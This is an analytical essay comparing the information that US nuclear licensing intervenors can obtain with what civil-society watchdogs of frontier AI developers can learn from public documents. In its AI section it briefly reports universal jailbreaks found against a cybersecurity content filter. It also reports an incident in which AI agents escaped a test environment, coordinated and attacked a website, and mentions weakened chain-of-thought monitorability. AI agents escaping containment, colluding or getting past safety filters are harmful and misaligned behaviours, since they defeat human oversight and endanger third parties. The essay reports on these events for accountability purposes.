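# Expertise and access barriers facing civil-society watchdogs of frontier AI developers

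## Who watches nuclear operators and AI developers from outside, and what do they need?

Citizen groups have contested nuclear power plants in the United States since the 1960s. Much more recently, a handful of civil-society groups have begun similar work on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both kinds of group face organisations that know far more than they do about a hazardous technology and have reasons to present it favourably, but the nuclear and AI groups have very different resources.

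San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian citizens' group, began contesting the operating licence of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in 1973. Its members could read the safety analysis report that the utility had to file with its application. These reports run to many volumes and cover the site, the design, the accidents the engineers have planned for, and the calculations behind their claim that the plant would withstand them. Parts of a nuclear file stay confidential for commercial or security reasons, but a group can ask an engineer to look for flaws in the rest.

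In September 2026, OpenAI was rolling out a model called Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own evaluations had found a substantial decline in how much the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering, could reveal about potential misbehaviour. OpenAI disclosed this, but a group that suspected the decline was worse than stated had little evidence to examine beyond OpenAI's account of the tests and the product itself. It had no right to the test records, and there was no licensing hearing at which to ask for them.

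### The roles

A regulator is a public body with legal power over the operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates American civilian reactors and can refuse a licence, fine a plant or shut it down. No US statute requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model.

An intervenor is a person or group that the NRC's licensing judges have allowed to contest a license application as a party to the proceeding. To be admitted, an intervenor needs at least one contention, which is a specific, supported objection that the judges agree to hear, so general opposition to nuclear power is not enough.

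An AI watchdog is a civil-society group that scrutinises AI developers without needing their permission. An outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, tests a developer's models or practices by agreement with that developer. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the company with some of the access its employees have. AI companies began offering this arrangement to selected organisations in autumn 2026.

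A watchdog can choose its target and publish when it likes without the company's consent, but an evaluator who wants access to anything beyond the public product usually needs that consent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers typically grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. The evaluators with the most access are therefore also those whose work the company can most easily influence.

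Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, but the developer still keeps some control. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Their test of independence is fairly demanding. An evaluator must be able to choose targets without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue from one model release to the next, and try to make the system fail without putting its own access at risk. A watchdog that works only from public documents passes most of this test easily, but mainly because it doesn't depend on the company for anything.

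There are not many AI watchdogs, and they differ a lot in size and method. The main ones are:

- The Midas Project, founded by Tyler Johnston, which tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. With another nonprofit it produced The OpenAI Files, announced in Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It is still active: Johnston was commenting on OpenAI's safety incidents in September 2026.
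- The Future of Life Institute, which publishes an AI Safety Index. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, described an edition that graded eight companies on matters such as risk assessment and current harms. Another round of grades in July 2026 was the occasion for Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).
- SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. Two of its staff were among the co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026.
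- AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of safety practices that Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024 as a solo project, with no funding and no organisation behind it. Whether it is still being kept up is unclear.
- Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy organisation dating from 1971, which lobbies and litigates across many industries. It is the odd one out, since AI is only one of its subjects, and it has also campaigned against nuclear power.

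### How a US reactor gets its licence

Traditionally a utility needs two approvals from the NRC, a permit to build the reactor and then a licence to run it. Since 1989 it has also been able to apply for both at once. (A presidential order of May 2025 told the commission to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months, so parts of the process that intervenors have known for decades are changing.)

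The utility first files an application, which includes a safety analysis report and a report on environmental effects. If NRC staff find the application complete enough to review, they open a docket, the official file of documents in the proceeding, and publish a notice that people may ask for a hearing. The staff then review the application, often for years, and exchange written questions and answers with the utility. At the end, the staff write their own safety evaluation and environmental review, and a standing committee of outside experts gives its opinion on the safety case.

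Intervenors file contentions alongside this review. A board of administrative judges decides which contentions to admit, takes evidence on those and rules on them. Each of these steps produces documents, and intervenors can read much of this material.

Nuclear plants keep producing documents once they are running. La Porte and Thomas (1993) describe this in unusual detail in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, because their research team had nearly complete access to Diablo Canyon for about six months from autumn 1989. At the time, the NRC stationed two or three resident inspectors at each plant and sent teams of up to 20 specialists on annual visits. Diablo Canyon's staff convened some 130 technical review groups a year to work out why things had gone wrong. Some of the problems became formal non-compliance reports, and some of those became event reports to the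 NRC.

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant wrote down so much that could be used against it mostly because the NRC could penalize it much more heavily when inspectors found a problem that the plant had missed. The two resident inspectors could not hope to find every fault at a site where up to 2,000 people worked, so the NRC relied on the plant to report its own. In one case, a small error turned up in an appendix to an engineering drawing seven years after the drawing had gone into storage. The NRC fined the plant a substantial sum and made it review all its engineering drawings for other mismatches with the physical plant. La Porte and Thomas caution that Diablo Canyon was well run and not representative. But the incentive they describe came from the regulator, and no AI company has a comparable regulator on site.

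### How a frontier model reaches the public

To train a model, a developer gathers a very large amount of text and other data and runs a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Engineers save checkpoints, which are versions of the model from particular points in its training. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. Much of this further training works by rewarding successful attempts. By the end, the company holds the checkpoints, training logs, records of how it divided up its computing power, and whatever its staff wrote down about behaviour that worried them.

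The company then tests the model, or in practice tests it at the same time. Some tests measure its capabilities, including dangerous ones such as helping with a cyberattack. Others check how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules for assessing and responding to severe risks from their models, and they are supposed to compare the test results with it. Testing produces transcripts, scores and internal arguments about what the scores mean.

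Internal deployment, a company's own use of its model, often starts before the public has heard of the model. Employees may use it to write code or do research, sometimes with access to important company systems. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to customers. The relevant records are usage logs, monitoring alerts and incident reports. Unless the company chooses to publish something, a watchdog may not know the model exists.

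Outsiders get access to a model when the developer puts it on sale, usually with a system card in which the developer reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Customers get black-box access, which means they can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access, the ability to inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, normally stays with the company. Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone with the necessary computers and skill inspect the model's internals, but they don't include the training logs or the minutes of the meeting where the release was decided.

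AI companies keep adjusting a model and the software around it even after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

A frontier model leaves a long trail of records, as a reactor does, but its developer has more control over what is disclosed. A utility must file its safety case before the NRC will consider a licence, and the staff's questions then draw out more information. An AI developer faces some disclosure laws but still largely decides what goes into a system card and in how much detail. This discretion is a large part of why most third-party assessment of AI still relies, according to Brundage and colleagues, on public information and public products.

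### Why an informed outsider might make a plant safer

It isn't obvious that citizen groups improve safety. An operator might well say that they cause delay and expense and that the engineers would do the same work without them. The best-known argument that they do improve safety comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with very few serious failures. Todd La Porte and colleagues studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, and La Porte summarised the findings in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

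La Porte argued that extreme reliability is expensive and tiring, and that managers find it hard to sustain without outside pressure. In La Porte's account, "aggressive, knowledgeable" watchers, including citizen groups as well as regulators, make it more likely that managers and regulators will treat safety spending as legitimate and absorb the cost. For this to work, the watchers must have full, credible and current information about how the system is performing.

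The research makes a decent case for informed watchers in general, but for citizen groups in particular the case is more of a plausible hypothesis. La Porte warned that the findings rest on a few cases that are not a systematic sample. At Diablo Canyon, the watchers with the clearest influence were the resident inspectors, who could hold up a reactor earning $2.4 million a day. La Porte and Thomas mention citizen groups there only as part of a strong informal presence, along with the press and local government.

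### Five things a watchdog needs

La Porte's condition covers information. A watchdog needs to see enough of the records described above to check the operator's claims without relying on the operator's summary of those records.

A watchdog also needs expertise, because a safety analysis or a set of test transcripts is no use to someone who can't tell a normal result from an alarming one. People with this expertise have often worked for the operator or want to work there.

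Money pays for experts, lawyers and, in AI, the computing power to run tests. It also keeps a group going after its founder gets tired.

The fourth need is legal standing, the entitlement to bring a particular challenge, which usually depends on a personal stake in the outcome. Someone who lives close to a reactor can often show such a stake. This is much harder with an AI model, because physical proximity doesn't identify who is affected. To challenge a breach of a statute, a group may also need a private right of action, a provision that lets private parties as well as the government sue to enforce the law. Getting into a proceeding matters partly because of discovery, the process by which the parties obtain documents and answers from each other, which can sometimes produce information that a group could not get by asking.

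Finally, watchdogs need time, because a review is much more useful if they finish it while the decision is still open. Reactor licensing has usually taken years, but a watchdog may first see an AI model's system card on the day the model goes on sale.

The Midas Project's experience suggests that a group can have one or two of these without gaining the rest. The OpenAI Files drew on hundreds of sources, according to the Tech Oversight Project, so the group was well informed, judging by the public record. It also organised an open letter asking OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring, which gathered more than 10,000 signatures. None of this obliged OpenAI to hand over any documents, and OpenAI had a subpoena served on The Midas Project. The attention had not made the group large either. Briefly's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an undated repost of a news report, calls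 Johnston its sole employee. In September 2026, after an incident in which OpenAI's agents had run their own message board, Johnston told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover such events.

Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects for evaluating AI and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In one of the exercises, Kenyan researchers built new tests for fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. They had the expertise, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of the Kenyan team running the models itself. Across all the cases, evaluators who designed tests without controlling the necessary computing power, funding and model access were at most partially independent.

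## What information can nuclear intervenors obtain?

Anyone can read much of what a US nuclear plant's operator tells the NRC in writing, without living near the plant, giving a reason or joining a case. Those who join a case also get some documents from the company's own files, and a petitioner who agrees to confidentiality can sometimes see papers that the public can't. The NRC has tightened these arrangements several times, most recently in a rule that took effect on 3 December 2026.

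### The public file on a plant

The NRC keeps its documents in an online library called ADAMS, the Agencywide Documents Access and Management System. Every reactor has a docket number, and searching for it brings up applications, letters between the company and the NRC, inspection reports and other records. One reactor can have thousands of documents, many with titles that mean little to a newcomer, so the NRC has staff who help people search.

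The most useful document is usually the safety analysis report. A company that applies in two stages files a preliminary version to get its construction permit and a final version to get its operating licence, and it has to keep the final version up to date while the plant runs. The report gives specific assumptions that an outside engineer can check, such as the size of earthquake or flood the plant should withstand. But it often only summarises the underlying calculations, and the full versions may stay with the company.

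Intervenors can often learn which parts of an application to examine from the NRC staff's questions. When reviewers aren't satisfied with part of an application, they send the company a "request for additional information", and the question and the reply normally both go on the docket. Knowing which points concerned the NRC's own specialists saves a lot of time for a group with one part-time engineer. However, the staff also read some calculations through the company's online portal, in what the NRC calls an audit. Those calculations stay off the docket unless the staff need them to support a finding, and outsiders get only a summary of the audit. The staff's safety evaluation later gives their reasons for accepting the application.

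Once a plant is running, the records are more about how well people are operating it. The NRC posts inspection reports, event reports and performance data on its website:

- Inspection reports tell an outsider what NRC inspectors looked at over the past few months and what they found wrong. The NRC grades most findings by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. Inspectors examine only a sample of what goes on at a plant, so a clean report means less than it might seem to.
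- Licensee event reports are the operator's own accounts of certain mishaps, such as the failure of a safety system. The operator usually has 60 days to file one, and it must describe the event, the cause, the consequences for safety and the planned fix. It must also mention similar events in the past, which helps a reader to see whether an earlier fix failed.
- Performance indicators are figures that the operator submits every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of running. They make it easy to compare plants, but they are coarse, and most plants score green on nearly all of them.

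These sources show outsiders what the operator told the regulator, but much less of its engineers' internal communications. A group can request unpublished NRC records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act doesn't cover documents that exist only in a company's files.

### What admission as a party adds

A group must become a party to a licensing case before it can see any of the company's files. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the proposal that led to the new rule, cites an earlier commission decision that petitioners must examine the public material and set out their claims, with support, at the outset. A group therefore has to build its case from the public file first and can't use discovery to find out whether it has one.

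After the judges admit a contention, the company and the intervenor must each disclose relevant documents without being asked. Under the rules that still govern cases opened before December 2026, they have 30 days to make their first disclosures and must then keep them up to date. Each side must name the experts and other people whose opinions it relies on, hand over their analyses, and produce the documents it has that bear on the contention. The company's documents can include internal emails or a consultant's report that it never sent to the NRC. Each side must also list the relevant documents it is withholding as privileged, so the other side knows they exist.

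The duty to disclose covers only the subject of the admitted contention. A group admitted with a contention about flood protection will receive documents about flood protection, but none about the emergency generators unless floods affect them.

The NRC staff also had to disclose documents behind their review and compile a hearing file, which contained the application, its amendments, the NRC's reports on it and the relevant correspondence. Most of the hearing file was already in ADAMS, so it mainly saved intervenors the work of searching.

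Each party can then present expert testimony, mostly in writing, and reply to the other side's experts. An intervenor's engineer can dispute a particular calculation, and the company's engineer has to defend it under oath. The judges, who usually include technical specialists, ask most of the questions at the hearing, and intervenors can suggest questions to them. An intervenor who wants to cross-examine a witness directly, as citizen groups did at length in the emergency-cooling hearings of the early 1970s, normally has to file a motion and convince the judges that the record would otherwise be inadequate.

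Under a more formal procedure, called subpart G, the parties can question each other's witnesses before the hearing and cross-examine them during it. A reactor case could move to subpart G if it depended on whether an eyewitness was telling the truth, but the NRC noted in the 2026 proposal that no case had done so since the agency created this option in 2004.

Few groups get this far. According to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, the NRC expects about 15 proceedings a year to draw hearing requests. It expects to grant requests in about 60% of them and to reach an evidentiary hearing in about a third. At those rates, intervenors nationwide would start to receive disclosures in about nine cases a year.

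### What the NRC withholds

A company can ask the NRC to withhold trade secrets and commercial information from the public file. It has to justify the request in a sworn statement, and it normally supplies a public version with the confidential parts removed, so readers can see where material is missing. Reactor vendors often treat the detailed methods behind an accident analysis as proprietary, although a sceptical engineer would particularly want to check those methods.

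The NRC also withholds security-related information, such as drawings that would show an attacker where to find vital equipment. It classes most proprietary and security-related material as Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information (SUNSI). Safeguards information is a separate and stricter legal category that includes, for example, how a plant's guards would respond to an attack. Anyone who wants to see it must show a need to know and pass a background check.

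A petitioner can still ask to see SUNSI before filing contentions. If the NRC agrees, the petitioner signs a non-disclosure agreement and can then use the documents in the case, but can't show them to journalists or to the group's own members. This is quite a serious restriction for an organisation that relies mainly on publicity. But it allows an engineer working for a group that the company regards as hostile to read the confidential version, and the company doesn't choose the engineer.

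### The Pioneer reactors at Covert, Michigan

A current application shows how short the deadlines are. On 31 December 2025, SMR, LLC, a subsidiary of the reactor company Holtec, filed the first part of an application to build two small reactors, Pioneer Units 1 and 2, at the Palisades site in Covert, Michigan. The NRC accepted it for review in February. Its notice, *SMR, LLC; Pioneer Units 1 and 2; Phased Construction Permit Application* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 27 February, explained how the public could request a hearing.

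Part 1 of the application is in ADAMS and on the NRC's website. It contains an environmental report for the whole project, a request to begin some early construction work, and three requests for exemptions from NRC rules. The company planned to submit Part 2 within 18 months of Part 1. A hearing at this stage could cover only the issues under review in Part 1 and some basic facts about the company and its finances. A group worried about how the reactors would behave in an accident would therefore probably have to wait for most of what it wanted. Anyone can read the exemption requests, but the NRC offered no hearing on them.

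Some of the application is sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information (SUNSI). A group that wanted to see this material had to write to the Secretary of the NRC within 10 days of the notice. The letter had to identify the group and explain how the project might harm its interests, why it needed the documents, and why the public versions weren't enough to support a contention. The NRC staff then had 10 days to decide whether the group was likely to have standing and had a legitimate need for the material.

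| Day | Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 February | The NRC publishes the notice |
| 10 | 9 March | Last day to ask for SUNSI |
| 20 | 19 March | Staff tell the group whether they accept its request |
| 25 | 24 March | Last day for the group to contest a refusal, or for the company to contest an acceptance |
| 40 | 8 April | Staff finish preparing the documents and propose confidentiality terms |
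| 60 | 28 April | Last day to petition for a hearing, with every contention that doesn't depend on SUNSI |
| Varies | 3 days after a judge approves the terms | The group files its signed agreements and gets the documents |
| Varies | 28 days after a judge approves the terms | Last day for contentions that depend on SUNSI |

If a judge approved the terms on 13 April, five days after the staff proposed them, the group would get the documents on about 16 April and have until 11 May to write contentions based on them. The company would then have 25 days to answer, and the group another 7 to reply. This schedule is workable for a group that already has a lawyer and an engineer, but it would be very hard for residents who first heard about the project from the notice, since they would have had to find the application, read it and explain what was missing from it by 9 March.

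Experienced groups get round this by starting early. The NRC had announced on 22 January that the application was available, so anyone watching the docket had an extra 36 days. Petitioners can also miss an earlier date. They file electronically, and the NRC asks them to apply for a digital certificate at least 10 days before the filing deadline, which in this case meant by 18 April.

### What changed after 2001

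The public file was more open before the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the attacks, the NRC took its website offline and restored it in stages, without some of the plant-specific material that it thought might help an attacker. Judges in a proceeding on the McGuire and Catawba plants soon gave petitioners more time to file because security information was unavailable. In October 2004 the NRC also closed public access to ADAMS while its staff screened the contents. It restored most of the documents but still withholds the details of security inspections.

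Withholding a map of the vital equipment is hard to object to. But it mainly disadvantages groups concerned about sabotage or terrorism, which now have to argue that a plant is vulnerable without seeing much of the evidence.

The NRC also changed its hearing procedures in 2004. The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) describes the purpose as making hearings more effective and efficient and focusing the parties' limited resources. Before the change, intervenors in reactor cases could generally use the trial-style methods of subpart G, including depositions (questioning a witness under oath before the hearing) and written questions that the other side had to answer. The 2004 rules moved most cases to a simpler procedure, subpart L, which relies on the mandatory disclosures and forbids almost all other discovery.

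This partly helped intervenors, because they received the relevant documents automatically and didn't have to pay a lawyer to draft demands and fight over each one. But they could no longer question an engineer under oath before the hearing about something nobody had written down.

Citizens Awareness Network, an antinuclear group in New England, and other groups challenged the rules in court, arguing that the law entitled them to fuller discovery and to cross-examination. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the rules later in 2004. It held that federal administrative law doesn't require discovery in these hearings and requires cross-examination only when needed for a full and true disclosure of the facts. The NRC had assured the court that the agency's judges would allow cross-examination in such cases, and the court left room for a new challenge if they didn't. In 2026 the NRC cited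 this ruling when it proposed to use subpart L for uranium enrichment plants too.

### The 2026 proposal

The first of the NRC's two main reasons for changing the rules again in March 2026 was speed. The president's May 2025 order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and a one-year limit for decisions on whether existing reactors may keep running. The NRC estimated that its hearing schedule would usually exceed those limits by a significant margin, and actual cases often took longer than scheduled. It therefore proposed to finish most contested cases within 8 to 14 months, and some simpler ones faster.

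The other reason was that ADAMS had made much of the old disclosure system redundant. The NRC proposed to abolish the hearing file, which it called burdensome and of little value because the file covered the whole application and not just the points in dispute. It also proposed to end staff disclosures in most licensing cases. It argued that the staff already publish their correspondence with the applicant, that their disclosures largely repeat the applicant's, and that much of the rest consists of internal papers that the staff don't normally have to hand over. The applicant would still have to disclose its documents, but within 20 days instead of 30. Parties could leave out unpublished drafts, and could stop updating their disclosures once the evidentiary hearing began.

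Some lawyers thought the NRC's contested hearings needed streamlining. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) describes the process as formalistic, lengthy and costly, with long disputes over issues that mattered little for safety or the environment.

The NRC is probably right about the hearing file, because a competent group can find most of those documents itself and the NRC's librarians can help. The case for ending the staff's disclosures is weaker. Although the NRC calls its staff a neutral party with no stake in the application, an intervenor who makes an environmental objection is often challenging the staff's own environmental review, which the law makes the NRC's responsibility. In those cases the staff's documents matter most, and the applicant may not have them. The staff's disclosures also listed the documents being withheld, and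 ADAMS doesn't provide such a list.

Another objection was that citizens' groups would have had to hire lawyers, and the NRC doesn't pay groups' legal fees. At the time, a member or officer could represent a group without being a lawyer. The NRC proposed that only individuals representing themselves could appear without one. It said that non-lawyers had misunderstood the procedures and made arguments that judges couldn't consider, which may well be true.

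The NRC has also been changing the hearings it must hold on construction permits even when nobody objects. The commissioners have used these "mandatory" hearings to check whether the staff's review was adequate. Outsiders aren't parties to them but can read the questions and answers. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), an April rule, removed the requirement for specific environmental findings at the end of these hearings. The NRC's predecessor introduced those findings in 1972, after a citizens' committee won a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, but the NRC says the court never required them in that form. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) describes another 2026 policy, which puts more weight on public participation early in the process. Congress may abolish the uncontested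 hearings altogether, under a bill reported by Exchange Monitor (2026).

### The final rule

The NRC announced its final rule on contested hearings on 30 October 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) quoted NRC chairman Ho K. Nieh as saying the rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient". The rule applies only where the opportunity to request a hearing opened on or after 3 December, so intervenors have almost no experience with it yet.

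The rule sorts cases into three tracks. The Standard track is for the most complex cases, such as a new reactor that doesn't use an already approved design. Most licence renewals and amendments are Focused cases, and the simplest amendments are Expedited. On the Standard track, a group has 60 days to petition. The other side then has 25 days to answer, the group has 7 to reply, and the judges have 35 to rule on which contentions to admit. If they admit any, they have 135 days to hear the evidence and decide, for a total of 262 days from the notice. Gayed gives totals of 217 days for a Focused case, with 45 days to petition, and 147 to 162 days for an Expedited one, with 30 days to petition.

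The hearing file has been eliminated, and judges no longer have to hold an oral hearing by default. Parties generally don't have to disclose internal text and voice messages. It is less clear what happened to the requirements for the staff's other disclosures.

After receiving 33 sets of comments, the NRC dropped two of its proposals, which were to judge standing separately from contentions on a faster schedule and to make the parties file more of their evidence at the start. It also added 10 to 20 days to several deadlines for decisions. Gayed also reports that non-lawyers can still represent themselves. This was never in doubt for individuals, but it is less clear whether a group can still send one of its members instead of a lawyer.

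Gayed thinks intervenors now face time limits but no higher barrier to entry. That seems right about who can bring a case, since the tests for standing and contentions haven't become stricter, but it understates the effect on what intervenors will know while they argue it. Under the old rules, the evidentiary hearing generally began after the staff had finished their review, so an intervenor could first read all of the staff's questions, the company's replies and the final safety evaluation. Now the hearing begins soon after the judges admit a contention. With 262 days for a Standard case and up to 18 months for the decision on a new reactor, the judges might rule before the staff have published their evaluation.

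The rule has a partial safeguard, because the hearing can wait if the staff want to take part but aren't ready to take a position. An intervenor can also file a new contention when important new information appears, but the NRC's proposal gave a group just 30 days to do this in most cases. After a fixed date, the group would also have to show that the issue was significant and would probably change the outcome. The NRC also wanted judges to grant extensions only for extraordinary events such as illness or bad weather, though they had sometimes granted them because an application was complicated.

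Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*, a law firm's nuclear blog, describes the bargain as more effort early on in return for shorter and more predictable cases. That should suit an applicant with a permanent legal team. For a citizens' group, the early effort is the greatest burden, because it has to find an engineer and read the application before it knows whether the judges will admit any of its contentions.

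The Pioneer reactors may be an early test of the new rules. The notice for Part 1 came out in February, so the old rules govern any case about it. Holtec's subsidiary planned to file Part 2 by the end of June 2027. If the NRC offers the opportunity for a hearing on Part 2 after 3 December 2026, any group in Covert that wants to contest the reactors will have to follow the new timetable.

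## What can AI watchdogs establish from public documents?

No one keeps an official record of each frontier AI model, so watchdogs have to compile their own from what companies, courts, journalists and former employees have made public. The company under scrutiny usually wrote most of this material.

### What is in the public record

The safety framework is usually the best place to start, because the developer makes promises in it. METR compared a dozen companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Many companies promise to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before they have the right protections ready, and to test models thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating their capabilities. An outsider can check later conduct against these promises if someone has kept a copy of the version that applied at the time.

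System cards can be surprisingly frank. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, gives the results of attempts to get past a program that screens conversations for dangerous cybersecurity content. Testers spent 3,526 hours on this and found six complete "universal jailbreaks", which are tricks that worked on every request in a set of forbidden ones, and 132 cases where the program failed to block something it should have. The UK government's AI Security Institute then took about ten hours to build a jailbreak that got through on 78% of another set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 attempts at each.

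OpenAI released the model anyway. It said it had other layers of protection and would fix the gaps, and its Safety Advisory Group had found the safeguards sufficient. But the group relied on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI published only a summary of it, partly because the details might help attackers. Readers can therefore see the failures and the group's conclusion, but only an outline of why the group reached that conclusion despite the failures.

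The law requires some disclosures. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead people about whether they do. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of the risk assessments they made under the framework. SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to a state office, but the state's public-records law exempts those reports from disclosure. By contrast, anyone can read the event reports that nuclear operators send to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI.

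Companies sometimes publish accounts of their own incidents, but the full details may take time to emerge. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A month later, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described new information that the agents had communicated and cooperated before the attack. A watchdog relying only on OpenAI's first statement would have missed this.

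Lawsuits and leaks occasionally expose information that a company would rather keep private. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website that grades OpenAI on the year since its restructuring, draws on documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the site, these revealed a pattern of dealings between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders had personal stakes. Such material is valuable, but watchdogs can't rely on lawsuits to produce the documents they need.

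The same site could check some kinds of promises more easily than others. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required its nonprofit foundation to add one director who didn't also sit on the board of the business. Anyone could check this, because the names of board members are public, and the site acknowledges that OpenAI met the requirement with about six weeks to spare. The agreement also requires the foundation to give its safety committee enough staff and resources, but on this the site could do little more than report other watchdogs' doubts.

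Much less public information is available about many products built on these models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 leading AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel. Only four had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself.

### Federal reviews that the public can't read

The US government now reviews some AI models before release but, unlike the NRC, it has not published its rules. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework and will share the details only with participating companies. The order also makes the process for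 measuring models' hacking abilities classified.

A watchdog doesn't know exactly which models the government reviews or what it expects of them, whereas anyone who reads the NRC's notices at least knows that a review is under way.

More than two dozen organisations wrote to the White House in September asking it to release its AI framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) lists signatories as politically distant as Public Citizen and the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework and the legal reasoning behind it. The White House had also generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of the discussions, so some businesses share the watchdogs' complaint.

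The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main AI testing unit, used to publish some of its findings. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to continue testing, and it is unclear whether the pause has ended. During such a pause, outsiders have to rely largely on the companies to learn the results. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex included a paragraph on CAISI's findings, but OpenAI decided what went into it.

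The public record may change soon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also described three federal proposals for a new AI regulator within the Commerce Department, none of which Congress has passed. Audits would produce a lot of new evidence, but watchdogs will benefit only if someone publishes it.

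### How watchdogs turn documents into ratings

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies roughly as a school would. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator is whether independent experts had meaningful access to a model before its release. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that public documents tend to leave out, such as whistleblowing policies and any financial ties to its outside evaluators.

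Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could decide how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them by domain. Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey? |
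|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Since the domains count equally, an indicator can carry more weight in a domain that has fewer of them. Existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that might match or exceed human abilities, has four indicators, while information sharing has ten. If the experts weigh indicators evenly within each domain, one existential-safety indicator counts two and a half times as much as one information-sharing indicator. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, so weighting the domains equally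 lowered every company's grade.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. The index rewards openness directly, and answering the institute's own survey is one of its 37 indicators, though more open companies may also take more care. Another indicator reflects a policy position more than a safety practice: whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

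The choice of experts also matters. The institute says it picked people without conflicts of interest, but Axios pointed out that several of them share serious concerns about advanced AI and that the institute itself has long campaigned on the subject. One panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex case described below. A panel with more sceptics might well have marked existential safety less harshly, but it seems less likely that it would have changed the order of the companies much.

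SaferAI rates only the text of the safety frameworks, using weights fixed in advance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

An older table published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows how this sort of weighting works. Risk identification made up 25% of the total score, and classifying known risks made up 40% of that 25%. Half of the marks for known risks were for covering those in the research literature, and half were for justifying any omissions. Anthropic got 50% for coverage and 10% for justification, which averages to 30%. It got nothing for its search for unknown risks, which made up another 20% of the risk identification score. With the remaining criteria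 included, Anthropic scored 28% on risk identification, which added 7 points to its overall score out of 100.

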